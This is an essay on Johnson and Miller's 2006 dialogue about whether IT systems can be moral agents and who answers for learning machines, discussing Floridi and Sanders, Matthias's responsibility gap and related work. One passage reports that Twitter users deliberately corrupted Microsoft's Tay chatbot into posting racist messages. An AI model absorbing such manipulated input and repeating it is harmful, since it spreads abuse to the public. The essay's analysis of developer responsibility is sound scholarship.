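# Johnson and Miller's 2006 dialogue on responsibility, moral agency and IT systems

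## What is the dialogue, and what debate did it enter?

*A dialogue on responsibility, moral agency, and IT systems* (2006) is a five-page written conversation between Deborah G. Johnson, a philosopher then at the University of Virginia, and Keith W. Miller, a computer scientist then at the University of Illinois at Springfield. They discuss whether an IT system can be a moral agent and who is responsible for what it does. IT systems here include computers and software in use, from simple programs to systems that learn. A moral agent is a being whose actions others can judge right or wrong. On the traditional view, others can also hold it responsible for those actions.

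The dialogue appears on pages 272 to 276 of the proceedings of the Symposium on Applied Computing, a yearly conference of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). Bourgogne University hosted the 2006 meeting in Dijon from 23 to 27 April, according to ACM SIGAPP's *Final Program* (2006). The meeting was mostly technical. By ACM SIGAPP's count, the track on computer ethics and human values received 11 submissions and published 4, while the data mining track received 59 and published 20. Miller wrote the ethics track's editorial message. The bibliographic database researchr lists the dialogue after a paper on professional responsibility in software development and another on moral responsibility and human enhancement.

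In the dialogue's abstract, Johnson and Miller write that they wanted to express some of their ideas and remaining questions. They report some progress but concede that they "haven't come to anything close to agreement on several important points", which they do not list there. They describe what they have as nearer to "a web of connecting ideas" than to a set of conclusions. This account relies on that abstract and the dialogue's reference list, and it takes each author's position from their other papers of the time.

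The dialogue form suits two people who disagree about whether a program can be a moral agent. In an ordinary co-authored paper, both would have to endorse every sentence, so they would have to drop the question or hedge until they could agree on the wording. In a dialogue, each speaker answers only for their own lines, an objection can go unanswered, and a passage can end on a question where a paper would need a claim. The form also makes the work harder for later readers to cite, because on a disputed point there is no "Johnson and Miller view", only what one of them held at that point in the conversation.

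### The traditional link between agency and responsibility

In ordinary moral thought, asking whether something is a moral agent is nearly the same as asking whether we can hold it responsible. In *How do we Develop Ethically Aware AI?*, a master's thesis on artificial moral agents, Luthra (2018) treats responsibility for one's actions as what makes someone a moral agent, and sets out three conditions for responsibility that most scholars accept. The first is control over the outcome. Someone who bruises a friend's face during an epileptic seizure is not to blame, because they could not have moved otherwise. The second is enough knowledge to weigh the consequences. The third, and the most contested, is freedom, which coercion removes.

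A machine seems to fail at least the last two. It can cause harm, but on the traditional view it neither understands the harm nor freely chooses it, so we look for someone to blame among the people who built or used it. Johnson had stated this view in 2001, writing that moral responsibility belongs to moral agents and that Western philosophy has counted only human beings among them.

By 2006 philosophers had been questioning this boundary in several ways. In *Angels and artifacts*, Miller and Larson (2005) examined artificial moral agency from a software developer's point of view. They noted a lively discussion of the moral intent and effects of speed bumps, and proposals to treat networks as candidates for moral agency. The proposal most relevant to the dialogue came from Oxford.

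### Floridi and Sanders's "mind-less morality"

*On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, by Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, appeared in the journal *Minds and Machines* in August 2004. Floridi and Sanders argued that artificial agents, meaning programs or machines that perform tasks without step-by-step human direction, can be moral agents without free will, mental states or responsibility. They called the resulting field of study "mind-less morality". Floridi restated the argument, with its definitions and examples, in a 2014 book chapter, *Artificial agents and their moral nature*.

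To begin the chapter's argument, Floridi imagines overhearing three people discuss an object they never name. One mentions its anti-theft device and single previous owner, another mentions that the engine is not the original and the leather is worn, and the third talks about running costs and the price of spare parts. They are probably discussing a car, and each describes it through a different set of features. Floridi and Sanders call such a set a level of abstraction. Formally, it is a finite, non-empty set of observables, where an observable is a variable with a declared type, together with a statement of the feature it represents. They argue that nobody can sensibly ask whether something is an agent without first fixing the level of abstraction.

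At a very coarse level, an agent is anything that starts a change in its surroundings. An earthquake passes that test. To shut earthquakes out, Floridi and Sanders add three criteria, all of which treat a system as a collection of states plus rules for moving between them:

- Interactivity: the system and its environment can act on each other, for instance through input and output.
- Autonomy: the system can change its state without a direct stimulus from outside.
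- Adaptability: the system's interactions can change the rules by which it changes state, so that to an observer it seems to learn from experience.

These requirements are weaker than they sound. A system counts as autonomous if it has two states and an internal step from one to the other, which has nothing to do with self-government as Kant understood it. The criteria still exclude a good deal. Floridi considers a hospital thermostat that reads the room temperature and the patients' condition and controls the heating. It is only interactive, so it is not an agent. A future version that was autonomous and could revise its own criteria for operating would be one. A company also counts as an agent at a suitable level of abstraction.

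Whether the email filter counts as an agent depends on the level of abstraction. Suppose a subscriber can see every message that arrives and where the filter puts it, but cannot see the program. The filter is interactive because it takes in mail and sorts it. It is autonomous at this level because its state also changes in ways that nothing the subscriber can see accounts for. After the subscriber has corrected it a few times, it starts sending a certain shop's newsletters to the junk folder instead of letting them through, so the rule itself appears to have changed. The filter therefore meets all three criteria and is an agent at this level.

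Someone who reads the code might find that the program keeps a score for each word, adds up the scores in a message, and junks the message if the total passes a cutoff. Each correction from the subscriber changes some scores, but the rule has stayed the same since installation. The apparent learning is just this rule applied to different stored numbers. At this level, the filter is not adaptable, so it is no longer an agent, even though it is the same filter.

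Floridi makes the same point with Menace, a machine Donald Michie described in 1961 that learns noughts and crosses. It uses about 300 matchboxes, one for each position it can face. Coloured beads in each box stand for the possible moves, and a bead drawn at random decides the play. After a loss, the operator removes one bead for each move played; after a draw, the operator doubles those beads, and after a win, quadruples them. Someone who watches a single game cannot see the machine learn. Someone who watches many games sees its play improve until it stops losing, and at that level Menace is an agent. Someone who can also look into the boxes sees a fixed procedure and a changing stock of beads, and at that level Menace is not an agent.

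Floridi denies that this makes agency a matter of taste. He argues that people can rank levels of abstraction by how well they serve a given purpose, and since buyers of commercial software can almost never see the code, the level that hides it is appropriate for them. This reply is reasonable for buyers but works less well for the programmer, who has the code and for whom the same filter is therefore not an agent. That is an uncomfortable result in a debate about who should answer for software, because the programmer is one of the first people anyone would ask. Also, if people are physical systems, a person might not count as adaptable under a complete enough description of their brain, just as the filter doesn't once its code is visible. Either the test is too weak to support moral conclusions, or "agent" means much less here than it does in ordinary ethics.

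### From agent to moral agent

For Floridi, an agent is a moral agent if and only if it is capable of a morally qualifiable action, meaning one that can cause moral good or evil. He illustrates this with two agents, H and W, who monitor a hospital patient. Both respond to the patient's condition, make flexible decisions and revise their procedures in light of past treatments. H kills the patient and W cures her. One is human and the other is artificial, but an observer at the chosen level of abstraction cannot tell which is which. Floridi argues that anyone who counts one as a moral agent should also count the other.

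Floridi and Sanders use a threshold to decide whether an agent is morally good or evil. The threshold is a function of the observables, and the agent must keep its value within an agreed tolerance. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold, and evil if any action violates it. For the email filter, the function could be the percentage of messages that it sorts wrongly. If the tolerance were 1 per cent, a filter that never went above 0.3 per cent would be good, and one that reached 2 per cent would be evil. The moral judgement lies almost entirely in the choice of the 1 per cent, which, as Floridi acknowledges, human beings make. He also doubts that thresholds for human agents can be more than partly numerical.

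One obvious objection is that H and W look alike only because the description leaves out what matters, which is that a real moral agent acts intentionally and freely. Floridi answers that nobody has guaranteed access to the mental states of other agents, including humans, so an assessment should rest on what can be observed. He also argues that artificial agents are free in the sense that they are non-deterministic systems and could have acted differently had they chosen differently. This second answer is weaker, because the objector doubts that a program chooses anything, and a random draw from a matchbox is a poor substitute for choice.

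He takes the objection from responsibility more seriously and accepts much of it, agreeing that it would be ridiculous to praise or blame a piece of software. But he separates accountability from responsibility. On his account, an agent is accountable for a morally good or evil outcome if it is the source of that outcome. To be responsible, it must also have had the right intentional states. Oedipus, who killed his father despite trying not to, is accountable without being responsible. A search-and-rescue dog that finds a lost walker is the source of a good deed, although for the dog the search is a game.

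For software, accountability in this sense leads to repair. Floridi argues that re-engineering a program so that it stops causing evil does not punish it, just as building higher banks against a flood does not punish the river. He also proposes a scale of censure for artificial agents, modelled on human sanctions: monitoring and modification, then removal to a disconnected part of the information environment, and finally deletion without backup, which corresponds to capital punishment. But a river also causes harm, and engineers respond to it in much the same way, yet nobody calls it a moral agent. Only the three criteria of interactivity, autonomy and adaptability separate the filter from the river, and a sceptic can fairly ask why criteria so thinly defined should turn a cause into a moral agent. Floridi's motive is partly practical. Teams build software from ready-made components and other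 people maintain it for years afterwards, so the search for one accountable human often fails, whereas the program can always be identified as the source.

*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021), a later discussion of AI ethics, blurs the distinction between accountability and responsibility. It credits Floridi and Sanders with the view that AI systems could be made accountable for moral action, then calls this a "strong claim about moral responsibility", a claim that Floridi and Sanders took care not to make. Others shared their general position. Brey (2014) rejects the view that some or all technological artifacts can qualify as moral agents, but describes it as popular in the philosophy of technology. Johnson and Miller returned to the 2004 paper in *Un-making artificial moral agents* (2008).

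### What the dialogue cites

*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* is one of only seven references in *A dialogue on responsibility, moral agency, and IT systems*. The other six are a mixed group:

- Andreas Matthias's 2004 article on the "responsibility gap", his term for cases where a learning machine causes harm and nobody can fairly hold a human responsible.
- James Moor's "What is computer ethics?" (1985), an early attempt to define the field.
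- Edsger Dijkstra's 1975 paper on guarded commands, a programming notation that can leave open which of several steps a program takes next.
- A 2002 article by Desharnais, Lu and a third co-author on software agents that support the users of e-commerce sites.
- A web page by M. Russo on Herman Hollerith, the engineer who built punched-card machines to tabulate the United States census.
- A 1994 profile by L. Smith of B. F. Skinner, the psychologist who explained behaviour through its observable circumstances and consequences.

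Johnson and Miller consulted the Hollerith page and the Skinner profile online on 8 September 2005, so work on the dialogue was probably under way more than seven months before Dijon. Only two of the seven works they cited, the Matthias article and the Floridi and Sanders paper, are directly about whether machines can be moral agents or who is responsible for them. The reference list doesn't show how Johnson and Miller used these works. Skinner, a psychologist who set inner states aside, fits naturally with Floridi and Sanders, who judge agents by their observables, but Johnson and Miller could equally have cited him in a remark about training or in an objection.

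## Can an IT system be a moral agent?

In *Computer systems*, an article from the same year as the dialogue, Johnson argued that computers are not moral agents. But she thought that most people who share this view wrongly conclude that computers have nothing to do with morality. She complained that both sides of the debate talk as if these were the only two possibilities. She proposed that computer systems are moral entities, meaning things whose design and behaviour make a moral difference, without being moral agents.

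### Five conditions for action

Johnson starts from a standard that she and another philosopher, Thomas M. Powers, had drawn from action theory, the branch of philosophy that asks what separates an action from a mere event. For behaviour to count as an action, and so to be open to moral judgement, it has to meet five conditions:

1. There is an agent with internal mental states, such as beliefs and desires, and one of these states is an intending to act.
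2. The agent does something outwardly, for example by moving its body.
3. The internal states cause the outward event and direct it at some state of the world.
4. The outward event has an effect.
5. The effect falls on a moral patient, meaning someone whom it can help or harm.

Johnson thinks computers can plausibly meet every condition except the one about mental states. A running program changes the machine's internal states, and those changes light up pixels, make sounds or start other machines. These outward events therefore have an internal cause, and they can seriously harm someone, as when a signal turns off a life-support machine. She considers the worry that "internal" means little here because every state of a computer is physical, but this is no worse a problem for computers than for people, whose brain states are physical too.

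That leaves mental states, above all the intending to act. For Johnson, this is the mental state that arises from an agent's freedom and turns beliefs and desires into action. In her example, John and Jack have exactly the same beliefs and desires. Each believes that Mary is about to do something reprehensible, wants her to stop and sees a gun at hand. John picks up the gun, aims it at her and pulls the trigger. Jack forms no intending to stop her, so he does nothing. A causal explanation of the shooting can be limited to the trigger and the bullet, but an explanation of John's reasons has to include his intending, because Jack had the same beliefs and desires and did not shoot.

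Johnson argues that computers have no mental states, and that even if we called some of their internal states mental, none would be an intending that comes from freedom. She thinks that talking as if computers believed or wanted things stretches the word "mental" and blurs what moral agency is. She also warns that being able to model moral thought does not make a computer an instance of it, though she finds the confusion understandable because computers do things in the world as well as represent it.

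The example of John and Jack depends on their differing only in the intending. In a real case we would look for another difference, such as Jack being tired or slower to act on impulse. If we found one, ordinary causes would explain why only John fired, and freedom would no longer be part of the explanation. If there were none, it would be hard to say why the shooting was John's doing and not just bad luck. Johnson sees the difficulty, calling the nondeterministic character of human behaviour "somewhat mysterious", and says that morality makes sense only because of this character. Plenty of philosophers would agree, but it is an awkward test for machines because nobody can say what to look for.

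### What a landmine has and a stone lacks

The more original part of Johnson's article is about what computers do have, which she calls the intentionality of artifacts. By this she means that a designed thing is poised to turn certain inputs into certain outputs. For example, when someone types words into a search engine, it returns results. Its designers did not specify each result, but they built it to turn that kind of input into that kind of output. The engine stays poised to do so, but does nothing until someone uses it.

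Natural objects also turn inputs into outputs, but nobody designed them to. For example, a glacier might leave a boulder balanced above a path, and a hunter might lever an identical one into place there so that it falls on passing deer. Both would fall at the same touch. On Johnson's account only the hunter's boulder has intentionality, and the only difference between the two is how they got there.

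Johnson's use of "intentionality" is odd. Philosophers normally use the word for the way thoughts are about things, but she extends it to a boulder, even though she objects to stretching "mental" to cover computers. She does explain the new sense, and she never treats it as a substitute for an intending to act.

Johnson's main example is a landmine that soldiers bury during a battle and that kills a child who steps on it many years later. She denies that the mine acted autonomously, though it went off with no one operating it. Nor does she class the death with deaths from falling rocks, though the mine could not have done anything else once the child stepped on it. Designers made the mine to explode under any pressure above a certain level, whatever the source, and soldiers chose the field. None of them intended to kill that child, but their intentions explain why the mine was there and why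 it exploded. Johnson calls the designer, artifact and user a triad, and thinks that moral evaluation should cover all three.

The triad rests on the idea of a sociotechnical system, which is an artifact together with the people, practices and knowledge that make it work. Johnson says that when we think of a computer as a separate object, we have already mentally removed it from this setting. She uses this point to answer Floridi and Sanders, arguing that levels of abstraction are irrelevant to moral agency if they separate a machine's behaviour from the people who design and use it. The subscriber's view of the email filter, for example, leaves out the programmer's part in what the filter does.

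This is a stronger reply to Floridi and Sanders than the five conditions are. They reject the demand for mental states, so pointing out that a filter has none won't persuade them. But they already accept that some levels suit a purpose better than others, and Johnson can argue that theirs suits this purpose badly. Her concern is also practical, because she thinks that if we treat computers as independent moral agents, we overlook the people who create and deploy them and start to think of technology as developing by a logic of its own that nobody controls.

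### Computers as surrogate agents

Johnson and Powers, in *Computers as Surrogate Agents*, compare programs that act on someone's behalf to human professionals, a comparison that can hold even if the programs are not moral agents of the human kind. A lawyer, stockbroker or performer's manager pursues a client's interests within the limits of a role. The client authorises a range of activities, supplies information, and can sue if the work falls below a certain standard of diligence. A program that trades shares for its user is in a similar position. Johnson and Powers suggest that people should develop standards of diligence and authority for such programs, perhaps before putting them into operation.

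Johnson and Powers also look for places where the comparison fails. A human surrogate often has a duty to gather missing information and keep it up to date, whereas a program's information depends on its code and its user. Privacy is another difficulty, because a program may hold a good deal of data about its user, and they ask whether it could "know" when to hand that data to a government or a marketing agency.

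A lawyer also differs from a share-trading program in being able to refuse. We can blame a lawyer who does something disgraceful for a client, because the lawyer could have said no. A share-trading program might contain a rule that blocks certain trades, but then the person who wrote the rule refused them, not the program.

Johnson and Powers describe surrogate agency as a kind of moral agency, which seems to conflict with Johnson's claim that computers are not moral agents. In *Computer systems*, Johnson distinguishes agents in a strong sense, comparable to human moral agents, from agents in a weaker sense, which perform a task for someone and whose behaviour has moral consequences. This distinction removes most of the conflict. The trading program is an agent only in the weaker sense.

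### Could a nondeterministic program be free?

Johnson's case against computers being moral agents depends on freedom, so the obvious objection is Floridi and Sanders's claim that nondeterministic programs are free. A very small program helps show what this kind of freedom is.

Dijkstra (1975), in *Guarded Commands, Nondeterminacy and Formal Derivation of Programs*, a paper that the dialogue cites, gave each instruction a guard, a condition that must be true before the instruction can run. If several guards are true, any of their instructions may run. One of Dijkstra's examples sets m to the larger of two numbers, x and y:

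```
if  x ≥ y  →  m := x
 ▯  y ≥ x  →  m := y
fi
```

The part before each arrow is the guard, and the box separates the two alternatives. If x is 7 and y is 4, only the guard on the first line is true, so m becomes 7. If x and y are both 5, both guards are true and either line may run, but m becomes 5 in either case.

In another of Dijkstra's programs, the choice does affect the result. The program finds the position of the largest value in a list by storing the best position so far and comparing its value with each later entry. When there is a tie, it may either keep the old position or switch to the new one. Suppose the list holds the urgency scores of three hospital patients, 3, 8 and 8, and the hospital gives its only free bed to the patient whose position the program returns. The program starts with the first patient and switches to the second because 8 is more than 3. The third patient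 ties with the second, so the program may give the bed to either of them. It could therefore have done otherwise in a matter of some importance, but nothing in it weighs one patient against the other or resembles John's intending.

The choice need not be open in the running machine. Dijkstra's 1974 manuscript of the paper, *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and a calculus for the derivation of programs*, leaves it to the environment whether a human or a mechanism settles the choice, and whether the outcome is reproducible. The people who write the compiler, the software that turns program text into machine instructions, might decide that the first line with a true guard always runs. The second patient would then get the bed every time. If nondeterminism were freedom, the compiler writers would have removed the program's free will without changing its text.

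Defenders of machine freedom also point to neural networks, which can behave in ways their programmers cannot foresee. But unpredictable behavior can still be deterministic. A trained network with no random step always gives the same output for the same input, even if nobody understands why.

Johnson replies to the objection, without discussing programs, that some computers may be nondeterministic and so "free" in some sense, but not in the way that humans are. She then corrects herself, writing that it is perhaps more accurate to say we have "no way of knowing" whether the two kinds of nondeterminism are alike in the morally relevant way, since humans and computers are embodied differently. Three pages later she concludes that computer systems "are not and can never be" autonomous, independent moral agents.

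The conclusion is stronger than the reply justifies. If we have no way of knowing whether a machine has the right kind of freedom, we don't know that it lacks it, and we know even less about machines that nobody has built yet. The reply does support the more cautious claim that we should not treat a machine as a moral agent without evidence that it is one. We cannot inspect other people's freedom either, but we assume they have it because they are so much like us. Computers are much less like us, which is a good reason to be less confident that they are free but doesn't prove that they are not.

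*Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen's 2023 doctoral thesis, discusses a similar problem about consciousness. According to one argument, consciousness cannot be a condition of moral agency because people are competent at judging who is a moral agent without knowing who is conscious. Gudmunsen considers the objections that we do know other humans are conscious, and that a concept can have conditions which are very hard or impossible to check, and answers them by narrowing the argument to non-humans. Someone could try the same argument against Johnson's appeal to hidden freedom, but it would probably not persuade her, because nearly all our confident judgements about moral agency concern humans, whom she takes to be free.

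Johnson also uses the word "independent" to argue that computers can never be moral agents. She says that however independently future computers behave, they will be the direct or indirect products of human behaviour, institutions and decisions. That is true, but it is also true of children. To rule out computers but not children, she needs to say what is special about the way people make computers.

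### Angels and their maker

A year earlier, Miller and Larson had compared the question to one discussed by the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, whether angels could be moral agents. The worry was that angels might not be independent enough of God for their choices to be genuine moral choices. The same doubt arises about a program and its programmer. If a bank's program refuses a loan because its programmer wrote a rule against loans of that kind, it is hard to find a choice that belongs to the program and not to the programmer.

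The comparison has limits. Aquinas's God foresees everything an angel will do, whereas programmers are often surprised by their own code. A program can therefore do things its maker didn't foresee, even though all its rules come from that maker. Aquinas also believed that God created human beings, whom he counted as moral agents, so having a creator cannot by itself disqualify an angel. A later article in the National Catholic Reporter draws on the same period, from Aquinas to Duns Scotus, to address who is responsible for what AI systems do.

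In a later paper, *The ethics of designing artificial agents* (2008), Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf argued that the designer retains strong moral responsibility even for an agent that can learn, can modify its own rules completely and meets Floridi and Sanders's conditions for moral agency. Someone could accept this claim about the designer and still think that the program was a moral agent too.

### Does having a designer rule out moral agency?

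Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, argues that designing a machine is like secretly manipulating a person. Courtenage compares two stories about X, who wants Y to harm Z. In the first, X covertly blocks every option except those that harm Z. Y can still decide whether to ruin Z's reputation or empty Z's bank account, and if Y genuinely wants to do one of these things, Y can be responsible for it. In the second, X plants beliefs and desires in Y so that Y cannot conceive of doing anything but harming Z. Y then does what Y wants but is not responsible. For Courtenage, every machine is like Y in the second story, because its design supplies its goals and its way of choosing between them.

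Courtenage concedes much more to machines than Johnson does. The argument allows that they might represent the world and have a working concept of harm, so it doesn't depend on their lacking mental states. Courtenage also doesn't think that responsibility requires consciousness, since we blame companies for poisoning rivers and companies are not conscious. Companies have designs too, in their charters and policies, but Courtenage holds that they are still responsible because they are made up of people whose wills nobody designed and who can rewrite the policies.

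This gives Courtenage a better answer than Johnson's to the hospital-bed program. A doctor who rolls a die to decide between two patients has chosen to roll it and to abide by the result, whereas a program with a random step does both only because its designers built it that way. Courtenage thinks a machine that rewrites its own code is no freer, since it can only assess its design by standards that came from that design.

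But people also revise their values by standards they got from somewhere, usually from parents and schools, and we do not excuse them all. The comparison with manipulation is also weak because X overrode desires that Y already had, while a machine has no earlier desires for its designers to override. Philosophers of free will have tried to get around this difficulty with "design cases", in which a maker creates a whole person who will later perform a particular act, as the maker intended. Some philosophers accept that such a person could be responsible, on the grounds that nobody chooses the causes that formed them. Others look for a relevant difference, such as whether the person had a chance to examine and change their values along the way. On either view, a designed thing could be responsible if it had the right abilities or the right history.

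Courtenage concedes part of this. If a robot's only goal were to make people happy by being happy itself, and it had to learn from happy people how to do so, its design might influence it weakly enough to leave it free, much as teachers influence their pupils without taking away their freedom. Courtenage calls this a significant objection and does not say where the threshold lies. The concession limits the argument to machines that people build for a tightly specified job, which covers most machines but leaves the general question open.

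Gudmunsen reaches a similar position with a different argument. In the thesis, a moral agent must be able to respond adequately to moral reasons and must generally be responsible for what it does. Gudmunsen argues that no artificial agent yet qualifies and that designed systems generally cannot, because they are not autonomous, though some kinds of design may be exceptions. For Gudmunsen, the most promising way to make an artificial moral agent would be to let artificial organisms evolve, as artificial life researchers try to do, without specifying their values in advance.

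Johnson would probably not accept even an evolved program as an independent moral agent, because it would still be an indirect product of human decisions: somebody would have set up the environment in which it evolved and decided to use the result. For Courtenage and Gudmunsen, what matters is how far those decisions fix the program's values. Johnson's triad points to the designer and the user when asking who is responsible if a machine is not, a question Courtenage deliberately leaves aside.

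## Who is responsible when a system learns?

If a machine is not a moral agent, either a human is responsible for the harm it causes or nobody is. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that, increasingly, nobody will be responsible for the harm caused by machines that learn. The dialogue cites his article, and Johnson and Miller each later defended the opposite conclusion in other papers.

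### Matthias's argument

Matthias begins by summing up the traditional conditions for responsibility as control, and holds that it is unjust to blame people for what they could not control. He leaves aside whether determinism rules out control altogether, because societies have to assign responsibility whatever philosophers decide about determinism.

With an ordinary machine, control passes from the maker to the user through the operating manual, which describes what the machine will do. The manual can be unwritten, as it is for a candle. Everyone knows what candles do, so someone who burns the house down with a normal one is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Sometimes neither party has enough control. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth steering a vehicle through a sandstorm on Mars, when radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle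 falls into a hole, nobody is responsible, and society bears the loss.

He argues that learning makes such cases common. One of his examples is a tower with 90 floors and 16 lifts, controlled by software that uses reinforcement learning: it tries out actions and adjusts itself according to the results. During a week-long conference on floor 34, the software learns to keep idle lifts there. After the conference it has to unlearn this, partly by sending lifts to floor 34 while people wait elsewhere. The manufacturer cannot remove such errors, because the system learns from them. If an executive then waits half an hour for a lift and misses an important meeting, the manufacturer can say that the software had changed its own settings since installation and that nobody could have predicted that wait.

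Matthias argues that programmers lose control by degrees, depending on the kind of system they build. Someone who writes a conventional program can inspect and correct every line. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights that nobody can read as rules, though its makers can still test it before they sell it. If it keeps learning after the sale, their test results no longer apply to the machine in use. In genetic programming, simulated evolution produces the program, so the designer does not even write it.

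Matthias's argument also depends on two claims. The first is that people often cannot supervise these machines, because the machines work too fast or have better information than their operators. The second is that we cannot do without them, because simpler machines could not handle tasks like planetary exploration or automated diagnosis. He concludes that we will go on using machines that nobody controls well enough to be responsible for, and that it would be unjust to blame their makers or users.

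The claim that we cannot do without learning systems matters because it bears on whether the manufacturer had a safer alternative. In a footnote, Matthias concedes that the lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts that learn if it did not properly advertise their dangers. He calls this a different point, and adds that there might have been no safer system to choose. But if there was one, the manufacturer controlled the decision that mattered, which was what to sell. Tall buildings had lifts long before lifts could learn, so there surely was a safer system in this case.

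Matthias also dismisses statistical knowledge. Even if 97 per cent of lifts work almost perfectly, he says, that is no guarantee against errors and so no help in assigning responsibility. Yet manufacturers use this kind of knowledge to decide whether to sell a product. A drug company cannot predict which patient will react badly to a medicine, but we expect it to have a good idea of how many will. Matthias's own example of a program that diagnoses lung cancer is similar. Its designers chose to risk false alarms rather than missed tumours, knowing that some healthy patients would get a false diagnosis, though not which ones.

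### Johnson's program that learns as it spreads

In *Computer systems*, Johnson considers a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers and installs a worm, a piece of self-copying code, on each one it finds. The program learns from its attempts, so that over time neither its designer nor its user knows exactly how it works. Johnson argues that this does not make the case different from that of the landmine. The program learns as its designer programmed it to learn, and the designer, the program and the user still act together. The designer's and user's ignorance "makes no difference", except that they are engaging in "risky behavior" and ought to be careful about what they put into the world.

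This example makes her case look easier than it is. The person who launches the program wants to break into other people's computers and just doesn't know how the program will do it. A burglar who lets an accomplice choose how to get in is no less guilty for not knowing which window the accomplice used. The lift manufacturer, by contrast, wanted people to reach their floors and didn't expect the harm.

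A case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) is a better test. A programmer released an experimental worm on the internet, and it got out of control because it copied itself much faster than he had expected. Worms were then fairly new, and Friedman, who described the case in 1990, asked whether the programmer had been negligent if he truly did not anticipate the consequences. Today nobody would accept that excuse, because such programs are well known. How far ignorance excuses someone therefore seems to depend on what people in that field have had the chance to learn, and Johnson's "no difference" does not account for this.

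Her article contains the material for a better answer. When she sets out the traditional view of moral agency, she writes that we do not hold people responsible for consequences they could not foresee. Five pages later she says that the makers and users of learning programs start actions whose consequences they cannot foresee, yet she still counts these people as part of the action. These statements are compatible if foreseeing a particular outcome is different from foreseeing a risk. The worm's author could not foresee how fast it would spread, but he may well have been able to foresee that self-copying code might spread too far. To be responsible for taking that risk, he needed only to be able to foresee it.

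### A table that rewrites itself

Miller approached the question as a computer scientist. He and his co-authors Grodzinsky and Wolf asked whether an agent that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer was no longer responsible for it. They imagined an agent controlled by a table, and compared a table the agent cannot modify with one it can modify completely. They examined each case at both the user's and the designer's level of abstraction.

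Suppose an email filter uses a table that pairs each kind of message with a folder. If the table is fixed, the filter may surprise its user, but the designer can look up what it will do with any message. Grodzinsky and colleagues conclude that an agent with a fixed table is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for its behaviour. If the filter can rewrite every row, the original table is soon little help in predicting where a message will go. Matthias worried about this kind of case, but Grodzinsky and colleagues still hold the designer responsible.

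Their reason is that ignorance is no defence. Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, quote the earlier paper's conclusion that buyers, trainers and anyone who deploys an agent share the responsibility for avoiding harm, and that their ignorance of what the agent will eventually do is "itself an ethical lapse", even when unintentional. The filter's designer, for example, decided to let it rewrite the table, and could have made some of its rows permanent, such as one that keeps messages from a hospital out of the junk folder.

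But developers can't be at fault merely for lacking knowledge that nobody could have. Miller and colleagues themselves say that the nature of learning software effectively prevents developers, however competent, from understanding its code as they would an ordinary program's. Developers may still be at fault for releasing the software without that understanding, and this is the more convincing charge that the 2017 paper makes against Microsoft.

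In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot meant to learn how people talk from Twitter users. Some users set out to corrupt it, and within 24 hours Microsoft had shut it down for posting racist, sexist and anti-Semitic messages. The company said it had built in filters and stress-tested Tay, but that a coordinated attack had exploited a vulnerability. Miller and colleagues reply that learning software always has this sort of vulnerability. They argue that although the developers may not have foreseen this particular attack, they should have expected that Tay might behave in ways they had not planned for.

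Microsoft also had safer options. Miller and colleagues argue that staff could have monitored Tay closely enough during its first day to keep the offensive messages from the public. They also describe Candid, a social media platform whose software learned from users' posts to score them but published no text of its own. Matthias's claim that we cannot do without machines that learn therefore does not excuse Microsoft. The company itself accepted "full responsibility" for not seeing the possibility in advance.

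### Rules for the people involved

Both authors also proposed ways to settle responsibility before anything goes wrong. In 2011 Miller led a collective effort to write rules on moral responsibility for computing artifacts. Johnson and Merel Noorman summarise several of these rules in *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* (2017). Under these rules, the people who design, develop and deploy an artifact share responsibility. They can act responsibly only if they consider the sociotechnical system around it, and they should not deceive users about the artifact or its foreseeable effects.

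By 2017 Miller and his co-authors were asking more of developers whose software learns from the public. They argued that developers should control the environment in which the software first learns, admit what they do not know about the software, and test it for longer before release. They also wanted regulation, including something like the boards that review university experiments on people.

Johnson and Noorman had presented a draft of their own recommendations at a University of Virginia workshop in January 2013, and *Technology and Society* magazine posted the final version online in June 2017. Their main principle is that responsibility for what artificial agents do "resides with human beings". They recommend treating an agent as a sociotechnical system, which means looking beyond its operator for the people responsible. For example, the engineers who build a hospital robot have to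 test it adequately, and the hospital has to train its staff and check before buying the robot that it fits the hospital's procedures.

Johnson and Noorman also want people to address responsibility early, while they can still change the design. For example, a vehicle's makers could build in a recorder so that investigators can reconstruct an accident and decide who is accountable. They also recommend being specific about autonomy. A drone that takes off and lands by itself may still need an operator to watch it in unusual conditions, and calling it "autonomous" can hide that person's job. They recommend thinking in terms of responsibility practices, the formal and informal ways a community decides who owes what to whom.

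### Do human decisions settle who is to blame?

Johnson set out the theory behind these proposals in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2014), which Miller commented on in draft. She argues that people can decide to use a machine that nobody fully understands or controls without deciding that nobody will answer for what it does. The law already holds some people liable for outcomes they could not control. Johnson concludes that whether a responsibility gap ever arises "depends on human choices not technological complexity", and she and Noorman make the same claim in their recommendations.

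Johnson also objects that people who worry about the gap are speculating about future machines, and that such talk may make us comfortable with nobody being responsible. The first objection is unfair to Matthias. He said that machines of this kind were "already in use", in a passage that Johnson herself quotes. The adaptive lifts were one of his examples.

Her main argument does show that people can always make somebody accountable. She uses "accountability" to mean a relationship in which one party owes another an explanation and may face consequences, whereas Floridi and Sanders use it to mean only being the source of an effect. But an accountable party may be blameless. If the law required the lift manufacturer to explain every long wait and pay for the damage, the manufacturer might show that it had tested the system for a year and warned the building's owner, and that no safer design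 was available. It would still have to pay, even though it had done nothing wrong.

Matthias could therefore accept everything Johnson says about accountability and still hold that in some cases nobody is to blame. This need not be alarming, since he already accepts that nobody is to blame for the vehicle lost in the sandstorm, and societies have ways of sharing the cost of such accidents. It would be a problem if machines made these accidents much more common or if the victims had to bear the cost, and both depend partly on the kind of decisions Johnson describes.

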